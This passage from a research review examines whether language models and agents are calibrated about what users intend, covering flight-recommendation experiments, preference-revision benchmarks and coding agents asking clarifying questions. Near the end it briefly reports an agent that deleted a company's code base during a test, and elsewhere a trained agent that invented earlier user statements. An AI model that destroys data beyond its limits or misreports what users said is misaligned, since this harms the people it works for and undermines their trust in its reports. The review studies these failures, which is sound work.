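All eight language models that Qiu and colleagues tested fell far short of 81%. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after one round and 37% after five, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family, reached 58% after five rounds, a score the Bayesian Assistant reached after one. Step-by-step reasoning, numbers in place of written descriptions, and 30 rounds instead of five did not help Gemma 2 9B much. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason before answering would do.

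A low score in this test can mean that a model doesn't learn from the user's choices or that it starts from assumptions that don't suit these users. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. That is a sensible guess about real travellers, but 250 of the 624 simulated users have a positive weight on price, meaning they prefer to pay more.

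Tests with 500 human participants help distinguish between the two explanations. The participants stated their preferences and then chose among flights for five rounds. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because people's tastes are fairly predictable, but they didn't improve from round to round. Their failure to learn from choices therefore isn't just an artefact of the odd simulated population.

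The task was also harder for every assistant with human participants, because their choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The Bayesian Assistant was especially vulnerable because it assumes that choices always fit preferences. It gives zero probability to any weights that don't fit a choice, so one careless click can permanently rule out the user's real preferences. With human users, language models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself.

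### Training on guesses and training on true choices

The training used 6,240 five-round conversations between an assistant and the simulated users, in two versions. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often each model matched the user's choice after five rounds.

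| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models trained on Bayesian flight recommendations, which were often wrong, became more accurate than models trained on the true flight choices. The advantage carried over to a task with real shopping products, where Gemma scored 54% before training, 61% after training on the true choices and 73% after training on the Bayesian recommendations.

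In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) measured how often the same Gemma models' recommendations agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's, regardless of what the user chose. Agreement was 0.84 after training on Bayesian recommendations, 0.69 after training on true choices, and near chance for the untrained model.

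The likely reason is that a true choice depends on facts that the assistant could not yet know. Before the first choice in the two-user example, half the training conversations would give Flight 1 as the right answer and half would give Flight 2, with nothing in the text to tell them apart. The Bayesian recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, so it would be Flight 3 every time, and each example would show the model what that evidence supports.

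In principle, true choices can teach uncertainty too. The training loss is the same one that base models minimize, and it is a proper scoring rule. With enough users for every possible history of choices, the model would do best by learning how often each flight is chosen. But 6,240 conversations rarely repeat a history, so the model sees one outcome and must work out the odds from other cases. (Preference training also typically supplies one preferred answer per comparison.)

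Wrong answers alone don't explain the Bayesian teacher's advantage. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on true choices but replaced 40% of them with random wrong flights, its accuracy reached only 45%. The training method mattered less than the teacher. Gemma reached 66% when they used DPO, with the Bayesian recommendation as the preferred answer and a random flight as the rejected one.

### How confident the trained models were

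Neither kind of training included probabilities. Even the Bayesian recommendations were single flights, so a model that copied them perfectly would give each one 100%, however unsure the Bayesian Assistant was. The trained models still retained some uncertainty, and Tsvilodub and colleagues compared it with the Bayesian Assistant's by measuring how evenly each spread its probability over the three flights. The correlation was 0.61 after training on Bayesian recommendations and 0.30 after training on true choices. When the model trained on Bayesian recommendations disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice over its third.

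On average, the model trained on Bayesian recommendations gave its chosen flight a probability of 0.74, and the model trained on true choices gave 0.72. The figure for the Bayesian Assistant was 0.46, which led Tsvilodub and colleagues to describe the language models as more decisive and possibly less sensitive to fine differences in uncertainty. However, 0.46 is not the program's confidence that the user wants the flight. The researchers obtained it by converting expected values into choice probabilities with a formula called softmax:

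$$P(\text{flight } j) = \frac{e^{\beta V_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta V_k}},$$

where $V_j$ is the expected value of flight $j$ and $\beta$, here 1, controls how sharply the formula favours the best one. In the two-user example, once the program knows that the user is thrifty, it is certain that the user wants Flight 1. The formula still gives Flight 1 only 39%. With $\beta = 4$, the setting at which the program's probabilities came closest to the language models', it gives 54%.

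A better test of overconfidence is to compare a model's average probability with how often it matched the user's choice. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations gave an average probability of 0.74, and Qiu and colleagues found that it was right 76% of the time. The model trained on true choices averaged 0.72 but was right 61% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 11 percentage points. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from two papers, although the Bayesian Assistant scores 81% in both. The averages can also agree when overconfidence on some choices cancels out underconfidence on others. Still, this comparison is close to a measurement of intent calibration, because the reference answer is what this user chose.

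### Beliefs that a model holds but does not use

A model can recommend the wrong flight because it has a wrong belief about the user or because it doesn't act on a correct one. Qiu and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking models about the user directly, for example "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" To get a probability for each of the five ratings, they used token probabilities where they had access to them and otherwise the probabilities in the model's written response. They then calculated which flight those beliefs implied.

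The flights implied by the models' stated beliefs were often better than the ones the models recommended. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the implied flights were right 57% of the time and the recommended ones 51%. The figures were 50% and 42% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and 48% and 37% for untrained Gemma. Gemma's recommendation matched its stated beliefs only 46% of the time. When the researchers put the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs into Gemma's prompt, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

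These stated beliefs are probabilities about what a user wants. The experimenters knew each user's true weights, so they could have checked whether ratings assigned a probability of 80% were correct 80% of the time. Qiu and colleagues scored the beliefs mainly through the recommendations they implied, which tests whether the beliefs are useful but not whether their probabilities are calibrated.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recover the Bayesian Assistant's belief about each of the user's weights from the models' activations. The probes recovered these beliefs from both trained models, though better from the one trained on Bayesian recommendations, and recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

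Putting the recovered beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's own recommendation formula raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the model trained on true choices. That model's activations contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's output, so the researchers also edited the activations. They mixed in average activations from conversations where the user strongly favoured, for example, long flights. The model's recommendation should then change whenever the Bayesian Assistant's would change under the new belief, and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 0.77, while the model trained on true choices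 scored barely above 0.5. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tuned the details of the edit on the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, which may have put the other model at a disadvantage. The edits had less effect when the base model was a Llama model and almost none when it was a Qwen model. For Qwen, using the formula improved agreement by about the same amount after either kind of training (0.07 and 0.06), so there is no sign that training on Bayesian recommendations taught it to use its beliefs better.

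### Preferences that may have changed

Unlike the simulated flight users, real users change their minds. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that she likes savoury food. That preference becomes uncertain when she later mentions exploring local bakeries, and it is revised when she eventually says that she has come to enjoy something sweet.

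The paper distinguishes five strategies an assistant can use to respond: acting on the remembered preference ("exploit"), asking for missing information ("elicit"), checking that the preference still holds ("confirm"), offering options without committing to one ("hedge"), and changing course because of new evidence ("recalibrate"). To find out which strategies people want, the researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked them to choose among replies that used different ones.

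| Preference | Exploit | Elicit | Confirm | Hedge | Recalibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

The annotators largely agreed that an assistant shouldn't rely on a doubtful preference, but they disagreed about what it should do instead. Dey and colleagues therefore accept eliciting, confirming or hedging for an uncertain preference, and any strategy except exploiting for a revised one. For an established preference, they accept only exploiting.

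Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, were tested on simulated conversations. In one test, each model wrote its own reply, and a group of language models judged which strategy the reply mainly used. In the other, each model chose among four replies, two of which were acceptable.

| Preference | Acceptable when writing freely | Acceptable when choosing | Choosing, corrected for guessing |
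|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 83.1% | 90.3% | 80.6% |
| Uncertain | 36.9% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| Revised | 47.9% | 83.5% | 67.0% |

The two tests are not directly comparable, because random choice among the four replies would score 50%. The last column applies a simple correction that assumes a model either recognizes an acceptable reply or picks at random. With this correction, the gap between choosing and writing disappears for established preferences and shrinks to a still substantial 28 points for uncertain ones and 19 for revised ones. Some of the wrong replies had other faults, such as an unsuitable style, so a model could sometimes reject them without understanding the state of the preference.

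The models' usual mistake was to keep using the old preference. Exploiting was the dominant strategy in 83% of free replies for established preferences, 59% for uncertain ones and 52% for revised ones. A model that always exploited would score perfectly on established preferences, so we can't infer much from the 83% about whether models adapt. The results also depend on how the dominant strategy was judged. Replies often combined exploiting with a question or a hedge, so some replies that failed may have asked the user something.

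### An acceptable reply is not a calibrated belief

Dey and colleagues call the share of acceptable replies "strategy calibration", and note that they mean behavioural rather than probabilistic calibration. A model doesn't have to give any probabilities to be scored, so the score can't show whether the model's probabilities match frequencies.

Suppose an assistant is told about the bakeries and estimates an 80% chance that the user still prefers savoury food, and suppose that 80% of people who make such a remark do. Its belief is calibrated. If it suggests a savoury snack, the benchmark counts this as a failure, even though a poor suggestion would do little harm and a question would take up the user's time. If it is instead 99% sure but asks out of habit, it passes. The score depends on the model's beliefs, its conversational habits and the annotators' views about when a question is worthwhile.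 A low score is therefore evidence that models behave as if they were too sure of what their users want, but it doesn't measure how sure they are.

Other tests in the paper suggest that the difficulty lies in choosing a strategy. When told which one to use, models used it in 95% of replies. General instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason about the user's preference were much less effective. They tended to make models more cautious in all cases, and often improved performance on uncertain and revised preferences while worsening it on established ones.

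In four open-weight models, probes identified whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised with 80.5% accuracy, against a chance rate of 33.3%. Removing or amplifying that signal had no significant effect on the strategies the models used. The models may not use the signal, though Dey and colleagues acknowledge that they could still use the information by another route. The edit may also have been too narrow. Tsvilodub and colleagues saw no effect when they edited one position in one layer of their flight models, but a clear effect when they edited many positions across eight layers.

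Training this connection directly did improve the models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for bringing the strategy encoded in the model's activations closer to the distribution of human choices raised it to 65.5%. That distribution covered several strategies because people had accepted several.

In both sets of experiments, some models had more information about a user than their actions reflected. *DelegationBench* reports a similar gap between judging actions and carrying out tasks. Such a gap complicates any test of intent calibration, because a model that gives accurate probabilities when asked may not act on them.

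### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

Developers can avoid part of this problem by having a separate program estimate the user's preferences. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system for new users in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Two new users, such as a physical therapist and a patient, might both ask how to treat lower back pain but want very different answers. The program learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user a few questions, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule after each answer, and passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the reply.

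One version of the program sorts users into types. Suppose there are two equally common types (the numbers are invented). In the first, 80% of people want detailed explanations and 70% want worked examples. In the second, the figures are 20% and 10%. Before any questions, the chance that a new user wants worked examples is 40%. If the user asks for detail, the probability of the first type rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that they want worked examples rises to

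$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58,$$

although nobody has asked about examples. The program can use the same probabilities to choose the question whose answer it expects to be most informative.

With five questions per user, the replies' average alignment with the users' preferences was 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions itself. The belief model had about 12,000 parameters, and the language model had 8 billion. When two users answered the same question differently, the program changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject, while the trained language model did so 0% to 28% of the time.

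Alignment measures how well a reply suits the user, so these figures don't establish that the program's probabilities are calibrated. But the probabilities are explicit, so a developer could compare them with what users later say they want. Bose and colleagues gave the program a list of the 15 most relevant criteria for each task. The comparison would cover only the preferences on that list, because the program can't represent any others. In that respect, the program is more like a bank's intent classifier than a general assistant.

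The users in this experiment were also simulated, and Bose and colleagues made them answer briefly without volunteering information. When the researchers tried a more talkative simulated user, the language model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them. A real user would probably have objected.

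## Observations of agents given incomplete instructions

Most agents never state a probability about what their user wants. A coding or shopping agent just works on the request, sometimes asking the user a question. Researchers have therefore removed details from requests and recorded what agents do next. An agent that asks when details are missing, and continues when they aren't, at least behaves as though it were calibrated about the user's intent. How much this reveals about its beliefs depends on what else affects its decision to ask.

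### Coding agents and shortened issues

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects. For each issue, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. Human annotators had judged these issues to be sufficiently specified, so the researchers treated the originals as complete. They had GPT-4o summarize each issue so vaguely that an agent could understand the general problem but not solve it. On average, the summaries contained about 18% of the words in the full issue.

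Six models were each tested in three settings, in which the agent received the full issue, a summary alone, or the summary with an instruction to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full issue, or replied that it didn't have the information. Asking questions helped every model, with improvements of up to 74% over the summary alone. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

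These gains came from requiring the models to ask questions. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether agents ask at the right times. They gave each agent either a full issue or a summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. The moderate prompt told it to check carefully for missing information before starting, and the strong prompt told it that success depended on having all the relevant details. In the table, "missed" is the share of summaries for which the agent asked nothing, and "needless" is the share of full issues for which it asked something.

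| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Moderate: missed | Moderate: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 42% | 10% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 9% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 90% | 2% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 83% | 8% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 9% | 95% | 6% | 93% |
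| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of the summaries with the neutral prompt, but only 9% with the moderate prompt. The summaries were the same, so the prompt probably changed the model's willingness to ask more than its beliefs about the user. The 81% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model was far too sure of what its users meant. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer summaries and also asked about fewer full issues, so it must have become better at recognizing which issues were incomplete, not just more willing to ask. Llama asked about summaries and full issues at nearly the same rate under every prompt, so its questions were no evidence that anything was missing.

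Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything in this experiment. To get it to ask the compulsory questions, the researchers had to give it a separate phase in which it could only ask questions. It then asked roughly six per issue, more than any other model, and obtained the most information by one of the researchers' measures. It could evidently find things to ask about when forced to, but this doesn't show that it had noticed the gaps beforehand.

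Some of the "missed" questions may not have been mistakes. Agents were expected to ask whenever GPT-4o had shortened the issue, but an agent can sometimes recover the missing details without the user. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only the summary, it searched the code extensively and tried several solutions. Qwen relied more on what it already knew. In one issue about two-digit years, it recalled the relevant technical standards and guessed the required behaviour correctly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also suggest that models may have seen some of the solutions during training. Even the model that gained 74% from asking solved more than half as many issues without asking as it did with asking, so an agent that expected to manage alone was often right.

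The information missing from the summaries was also mostly code and error messages, which have little to do with what the user wants. When a user reports a crash, the agent knows they want it fixed but may not know which crash they mean. Real issues that annotators consider underspecified usually contain more of this technical detail, so the summaries may be easier to recognize as incomplete. A good agent must also judge which questions the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked for information they couldn't find there, whereas DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know.

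### A claim of well-calibrated uncertainty

*Ask or Assume?* (2026) tests a remedy on another underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified. The remedy is a multi-agent system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system resolved 69.40% of the issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent.

The abstract also describes the system as having "well-calibrated uncertainty" because it asked little on simple tasks and sought more information on complex ones. This pattern is sensible, but an agent with badly calibrated beliefs could also produce it. Suppose that important details are missing from 30% of simple tasks and 90% of complex ones. An agent that estimates these rates at 5% and 60%, and asks whenever its estimate is above 50%, will ask about the complex tasks but not the simple ones. Its questions would not reveal that it underestimates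 the rates by 25 and 30 percentage points. Testing calibration would require the system's probabilities and a record of how often details were actually missing.

Complexity is also different from underspecification. A request can be fully specified and still be hard to carry out, so an agent might ask more questions on complex tasks only because it gets stuck more often.

### Separate ratings for the action and the request

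A single confidence rating can't distinguish a difficult task from an unclear request. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has agents give two ratings at every step. The agent first rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, then chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or higher, it must ask for clarification.

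The two ratings resemble the two factors in the Georgia example. Matsnev describes action confidence as the agent's confidence that the action moves towards completing the task as the agent currently understands it. This is close to $P(a \mid d)$, while uncertainty about the request concerns $P(d \mid q)$. But the two ratings are tested in very different ways.

Matsnev measures the calibration of action confidence by comparing the rating at the final step with whether the task succeeded. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks and under every prompt, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. The other four models were overconfident too. On WebShop, a simulated online store, GPT-5.1 completed 32% of its tasks when the prompt asked only for action confidence. Its ECE was 0.48, which implies an average confidence of about 80%. Its ratings still separated successes from failures well, with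 an AUROC of 0.86. On REAL, a set of simulated websites, it also completed 32% of its tasks and had an ECE of 0.52, but its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

Part of the gap may come from comparing the rating with the wrong outcome. High confidence in an action may be justified if it was a sensible step, even if the task later fails. The model is asked only for "your confidence level" and has to decide what the confidence is about. As with the "95% confident" reply about Georgia's population, readers can't tell from the number alone whether it already includes doubt about the request.

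To test agents' uncertainty about the request, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks. In WebShop, the shortened requests gave only the type of product and a price limit, omitting features such as colour and material. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they omitted either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about a shortened request, it received the original. Matsnev then compared whether the agent had asked at any point with whether its request had been shortened.

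Precision is the share of the tasks the agent asked about that were stripped, and recall is the share of stripped tasks that it asked about. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. The table shows results averaged across the five models. The first two rows are for prompts that ask only for action confidence, and the last row is the score an agent would get if it asked about every task.

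| Prompt or strategy | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, not kept in the agent's history | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One rating, kept in its history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate ratings for request and action | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separate ratings helped considerably, but the agents still did worse on WebShop than if they had asked indiscriminately, and only slightly better on ALFWorld. GPT-5.1, for example, asked about only 11% of the stripped WebShop requests, even with a separate rating for them.

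Some models got WebShop backwards. With a single rating that it didn't keep, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about 10% of the stripped requests and, judging by its precision, about 60% of the complete ones. GPT-OSS-120B did much the same with separate ratings: 26% of the stripped requests and roughly 80% of the complete ones. One possible explanation is that a complete request names a colour and a size that the agent then fails to find, whereas almost any shirt seems to satisfy a request for a shirt. If so, these agents were asking because the task was hard, which is the same confusion that could lie behind the pattern in *Ask or Assume?*

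The ratings of request uncertainty aren't probabilities, so even a perfect F1 would not show that they were calibrated. On Matsnev's scale, 0 means the request specifies everything, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice about which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. A model that is certain that exactly one such choice is open should therefore rate the request 0.5.

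The prompt also includes the threshold for asking, so the model could decide whether to ask and then pick a number to match. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on ALFWorld, the share of stripped requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's share rose from 93% to 98%. Applying a higher threshold to the same ratings cannot increase the number of questions, so DeepSeek's ratings must have changed between the two runs. Either the model adjusted to the new threshold or the runs varied by chance.

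Matsnev also calculates the usual calibration metrics for request uncertainty, but again uses task success as the outcome. An agent can understand a request perfectly and still fail to find the mug, so these metrics don't measure how well the uncertainty ratings matched the share of requests with missing information.

Asking for extra ratings might also interfere with the agent's work. Average success across all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with separate ratings. Matsnev attributes the drop to the agent spending part of its limited reasoning on whether the request is clear. But with roughly 2,500 tasks per prompt, a 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

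### Weighing a question against its cost

Recognizing that a request is unclear is only part of the decision, because an answer may not change what the agent should do. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build an agent called REVOIR around this idea. The value of information is the improvement an agent expects in its results from learning something before it acts. For an ambiguous question, REVOIR works as follows:

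1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means.
2. The model rates how consistent each hypothesis is with the conversation, from 0 to 10. Dividing each rating by their total gives weights that add up to 1.
3. The model writes an answer and estimates how good it would be under each hypothesis. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
4. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it plays the user under each hypothesis and writes the reply that user would give. It then revises the weights, writes a new answer and estimates its value.
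5. The agent averages these values for each question and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and replying. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of answering now.

Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, and the model thinks there is a 60% chance they mean the state and a 40% chance they mean the country. It knows both populations. If a correct answer is worth 1, giving the state's population immediately has an expected value of 0.6. Asking the user which one they mean would let the model answer correctly, so asking is worth 1 minus a penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, which is better than 0.6. An overconfident model that gave the state a 95% chance would compare 0.95 with 0.9 and answer without asking.

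This rule differs from INTENT-SIM's, which was to ask whenever the readings were spread out. When two readings share an answer, as with the tallest building, a question reduces uncertainty without improving the answer, so REVOIR would assign no benefit to asking it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version that counts reduced uncertainty as a benefit in itself. With GPT-5.4-mini, its answers were about as good as REVOIR's, but it and a simple entropy threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

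The researchers tested question answering on CondAmbigQA, which pairs ambiguous questions with conditions that each specify one reading. One language model played a user with one of those conditions in mind, and another model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. ReAct is a common way of running agents in which the model writes a short thought before each action and decides when to ask the user a question. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B follow.

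| Method | Questions asked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until the weights are concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, short messages only | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, long messages allowed | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Model shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With this small model, REVOIR's main advantage was that it did about as well as ReAct while asking half as many questions. Sampling ReAct 20 times gave the best answers, but used more than three times as much compute as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better answers than every ReAct variant.

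REVOIR also asks fewer questions when mistakes are easier to correct. In another version of the test, where the user could correct a wrong answer instead of having to accept it, REVOIR's questions fell from 4.0 to 1.7 per conversation at a medium limit on message length. Adding the user's corrections brought the total to 3.1, still below 4.0. The agent estimates the chance of a correction as one minus its largest weight, so overconfidence would also make it underestimate that chance.

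The results were more impressive on ADAPT, where a simulated robot prepares breakfast for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The best version of REVOIR kept a separate probability for each possible preference. Given example profiles of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences after asking about two questions. A model fine-tuned in earlier research to ask questions satisfied 43% to 44% after about ten, and one that asked constantly satisfied 51% to 52% after 22. A model that knew all the preferences in advance satisfied 65.5%.

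### Are REVOIR's weights calibrated?

REVOIR requires weights that behave like probabilities, but neither the experiments nor the appendices test whether they do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come closest when they discuss a version that weighted complete sets of preferences. Without example profiles, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, compared with 49% to 52% for the version that used separate probabilities. They suggest that the complete sets "may be poorly calibrated", but they infer this from how many preferences the breakfasts satisfied. Their human annotators checked other parts of the experiment, agreeing with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases and with the automatic grader about which of two answers was better in 41 of 57.

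The weights may not be calibrated. The question "What is the population of Georgia?" is fully consistent with both the state and the country, so each should get a rating of 10 and a weight of 50%, even if most people who ask it mean the state. The ratings can also make the agent too unsure. Suppose a user's reply strongly supports one of five hypotheses, which is rated 10, and is neutral about the other four, which are rated 5 each. The supported hypothesis then gets a weight of only 10/30, or 33%.

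The researchers knew which condition each simulated user had in mind, so they could have matched the hypotheses to the conditions and counted how often those with a weight of 80% were right. They would still have learned little about real users, because the test set contains 380 pairs of questions and conditions drawn from 200 questions, and it counts each reading once, no matter how many people would mean it.

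### Fewer questions with more reasoning

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned when it ran under ReAct. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They interpret this to mean that the models use the additional reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

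Some of the other results suggest caution about reading this as growing overconfidence about intent. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had to answer without asking, it often covered several readings at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from five different productions. It had evidently recognized that the question was ambiguous, and its long answer removed the need for clarification. The grader didn't penalize the extra material, and with some reasoning these answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking under most methods when the user could correct it afterwards, which is reasonable if correcting a wrong answer takes only one more message.

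### Why an agent might not ask

The agent that deletes a user's log files without asking may have been too sure that the user wanted them gone. It could also have had a calibrated belief but misjudged the stakes. In the earlier example, where the agent's reading is right 60% of the time, an agent that knows this will still act if it estimates the loss from a wrong deletion at 0.8 instead of 3. In most of these experiments a low estimate would be correct, because nobody owns the files or has to keep what the agent buys.

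An agent may also carry on out of habit, whatever it believes about the request, because developers train many agents to finish tasks on their own. Qwen 3 Coder, which didn't ask questions under any of the three prompts, seems to fit this explanation. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call for training that doesn't reward task completion alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5's behaviour changed between prompts, which also suggests that its usual failure to ask was partly a default.

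An agent may also take an action that it knows the user would object to or has forbidden. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an agent that wiped a company's code base during a test run as an example of the harm that misreading a user can do. The deletion alone is equally consistent with the agent misjudging what the company wanted and with it ignoring a limit it understood.

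Asking questions is ambiguous in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly all the issues that were already complete when the prompt encouraged questions, and the WebShop agents may have asked because they couldn't find a product. Neither result is good evidence that the agents were well calibrated about what the user wanted.

Experimenters can narrow down the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If an agent asks before deleting the only copy of a file but not before deleting a duplicate, it is probably taking the stakes into account. If it states a 60% chance that the user wants the deletion and deletes the file anyway, overconfidence is probably not the reason, assuming it acts on the belief it states. Matsnev's agents already rate the request just before they act. If the prompt had asked them for the probability that a detail was missing, the same runs would have tested their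 calibration about missing details, though not about what the user wanted.

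## How calibration about intent could be scored

To score a model's beliefs about intent, researchers need a record of what the user wanted. Factual benchmarks come with an answer key, but for intent, researchers have to choose what counts as the correct answer. They could use what the user says or does, other people's judgement, or an intent invented for a simulated user.

### Choosing a reference answer

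The most direct method is to ask users what they meant. This works well for the Georgia question, because people know which place they had in mind, but less well for details they have never considered. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and asked them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could state a preference, or first request examples or a technical explanation. All 25 requested help on at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had requested examples and 75% where they had requested an explanation. An experimenter who insisted on immediate answers would have recorded some preferences that participants had not yet formed.

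When users are asked what they wanted can also affect their answers. If they are asked after reading the assistant's reply, they may report a wish that the reply gave them. Asking before the reply avoids this, although the question itself can also suggest wishes they didn't have.

Researchers could instead show the user several finished results and record which one they choose. The user then doesn't have to describe what they want, but the choice depends on which results they see and how well they can judge them. In CoShop, a benchmark by Saracay and colleagues, a simulated shopper who knows only a few of their own preferences talks to an agent for up to five turns and then picks one of five recommended products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94.3% accurate when it received the complete preferences at the start, but in the full task the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6% of the time.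 Sometimes the agent's report omitted or misdescribed the features that mattered, and sometimes the shopper hadn't learned enough to recognize the right product. If researchers used the choice as the reference answer, they would count a shopper who picked the wrong product for these reasons as having wanted it.

Acceptance is the easiest evidence to collect, because a developer can treat any result that draws no complaint as correct. But a user who meant the country of Georgia might accept a figure of 11 million without noticing that it is for the state, and the owner of the deleted logs might not miss them for months. Users can also reject a result because of a factual error, even if the model understood what they meant. Acceptance is therefore better evidence about $P(a \mid q)$, the probability of a satisfactory answer, than about $P(d \mid q)$, the probability of a reading.

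Another option is to show the same request to many people and record how their readings divide. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily researchers can misuse such data. The study used about 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human judgements on whether one sentence follows from the other. Researchers usually treat the most popular judgement as correct. By that standard, a forecaster that reported the exact shares of the judgements would always be right, but its average confidence would be only 75%. Its ECE was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing a model's probabilities with the full spread of judgements instead. Intent poses a further problem because the people who judge a request didn't write it and may lack its context. Some of their disagreement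 may also come from carelessness.

An experimenter who simulates users knows each user's intent exactly, but also decides how common each intent is. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, for example, many of the simulated travellers preferred expensive flights. Simulated users also tend to know unusually well what they want. Saracay and colleagues point out that if a user can answer any question, an agent's best strategy is to ask as many as possible.

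For requests with a few distinct meanings, the user's statement of intent, collected before the reply, seems best. For open-ended work, the user's choice among results is probably more informative than a statement, if the user has time and help to compare them. Simulated users are most useful for testing the scoring method itself, because the experimenter can calculate the correct probabilities only for them.

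### When there is no settled intent

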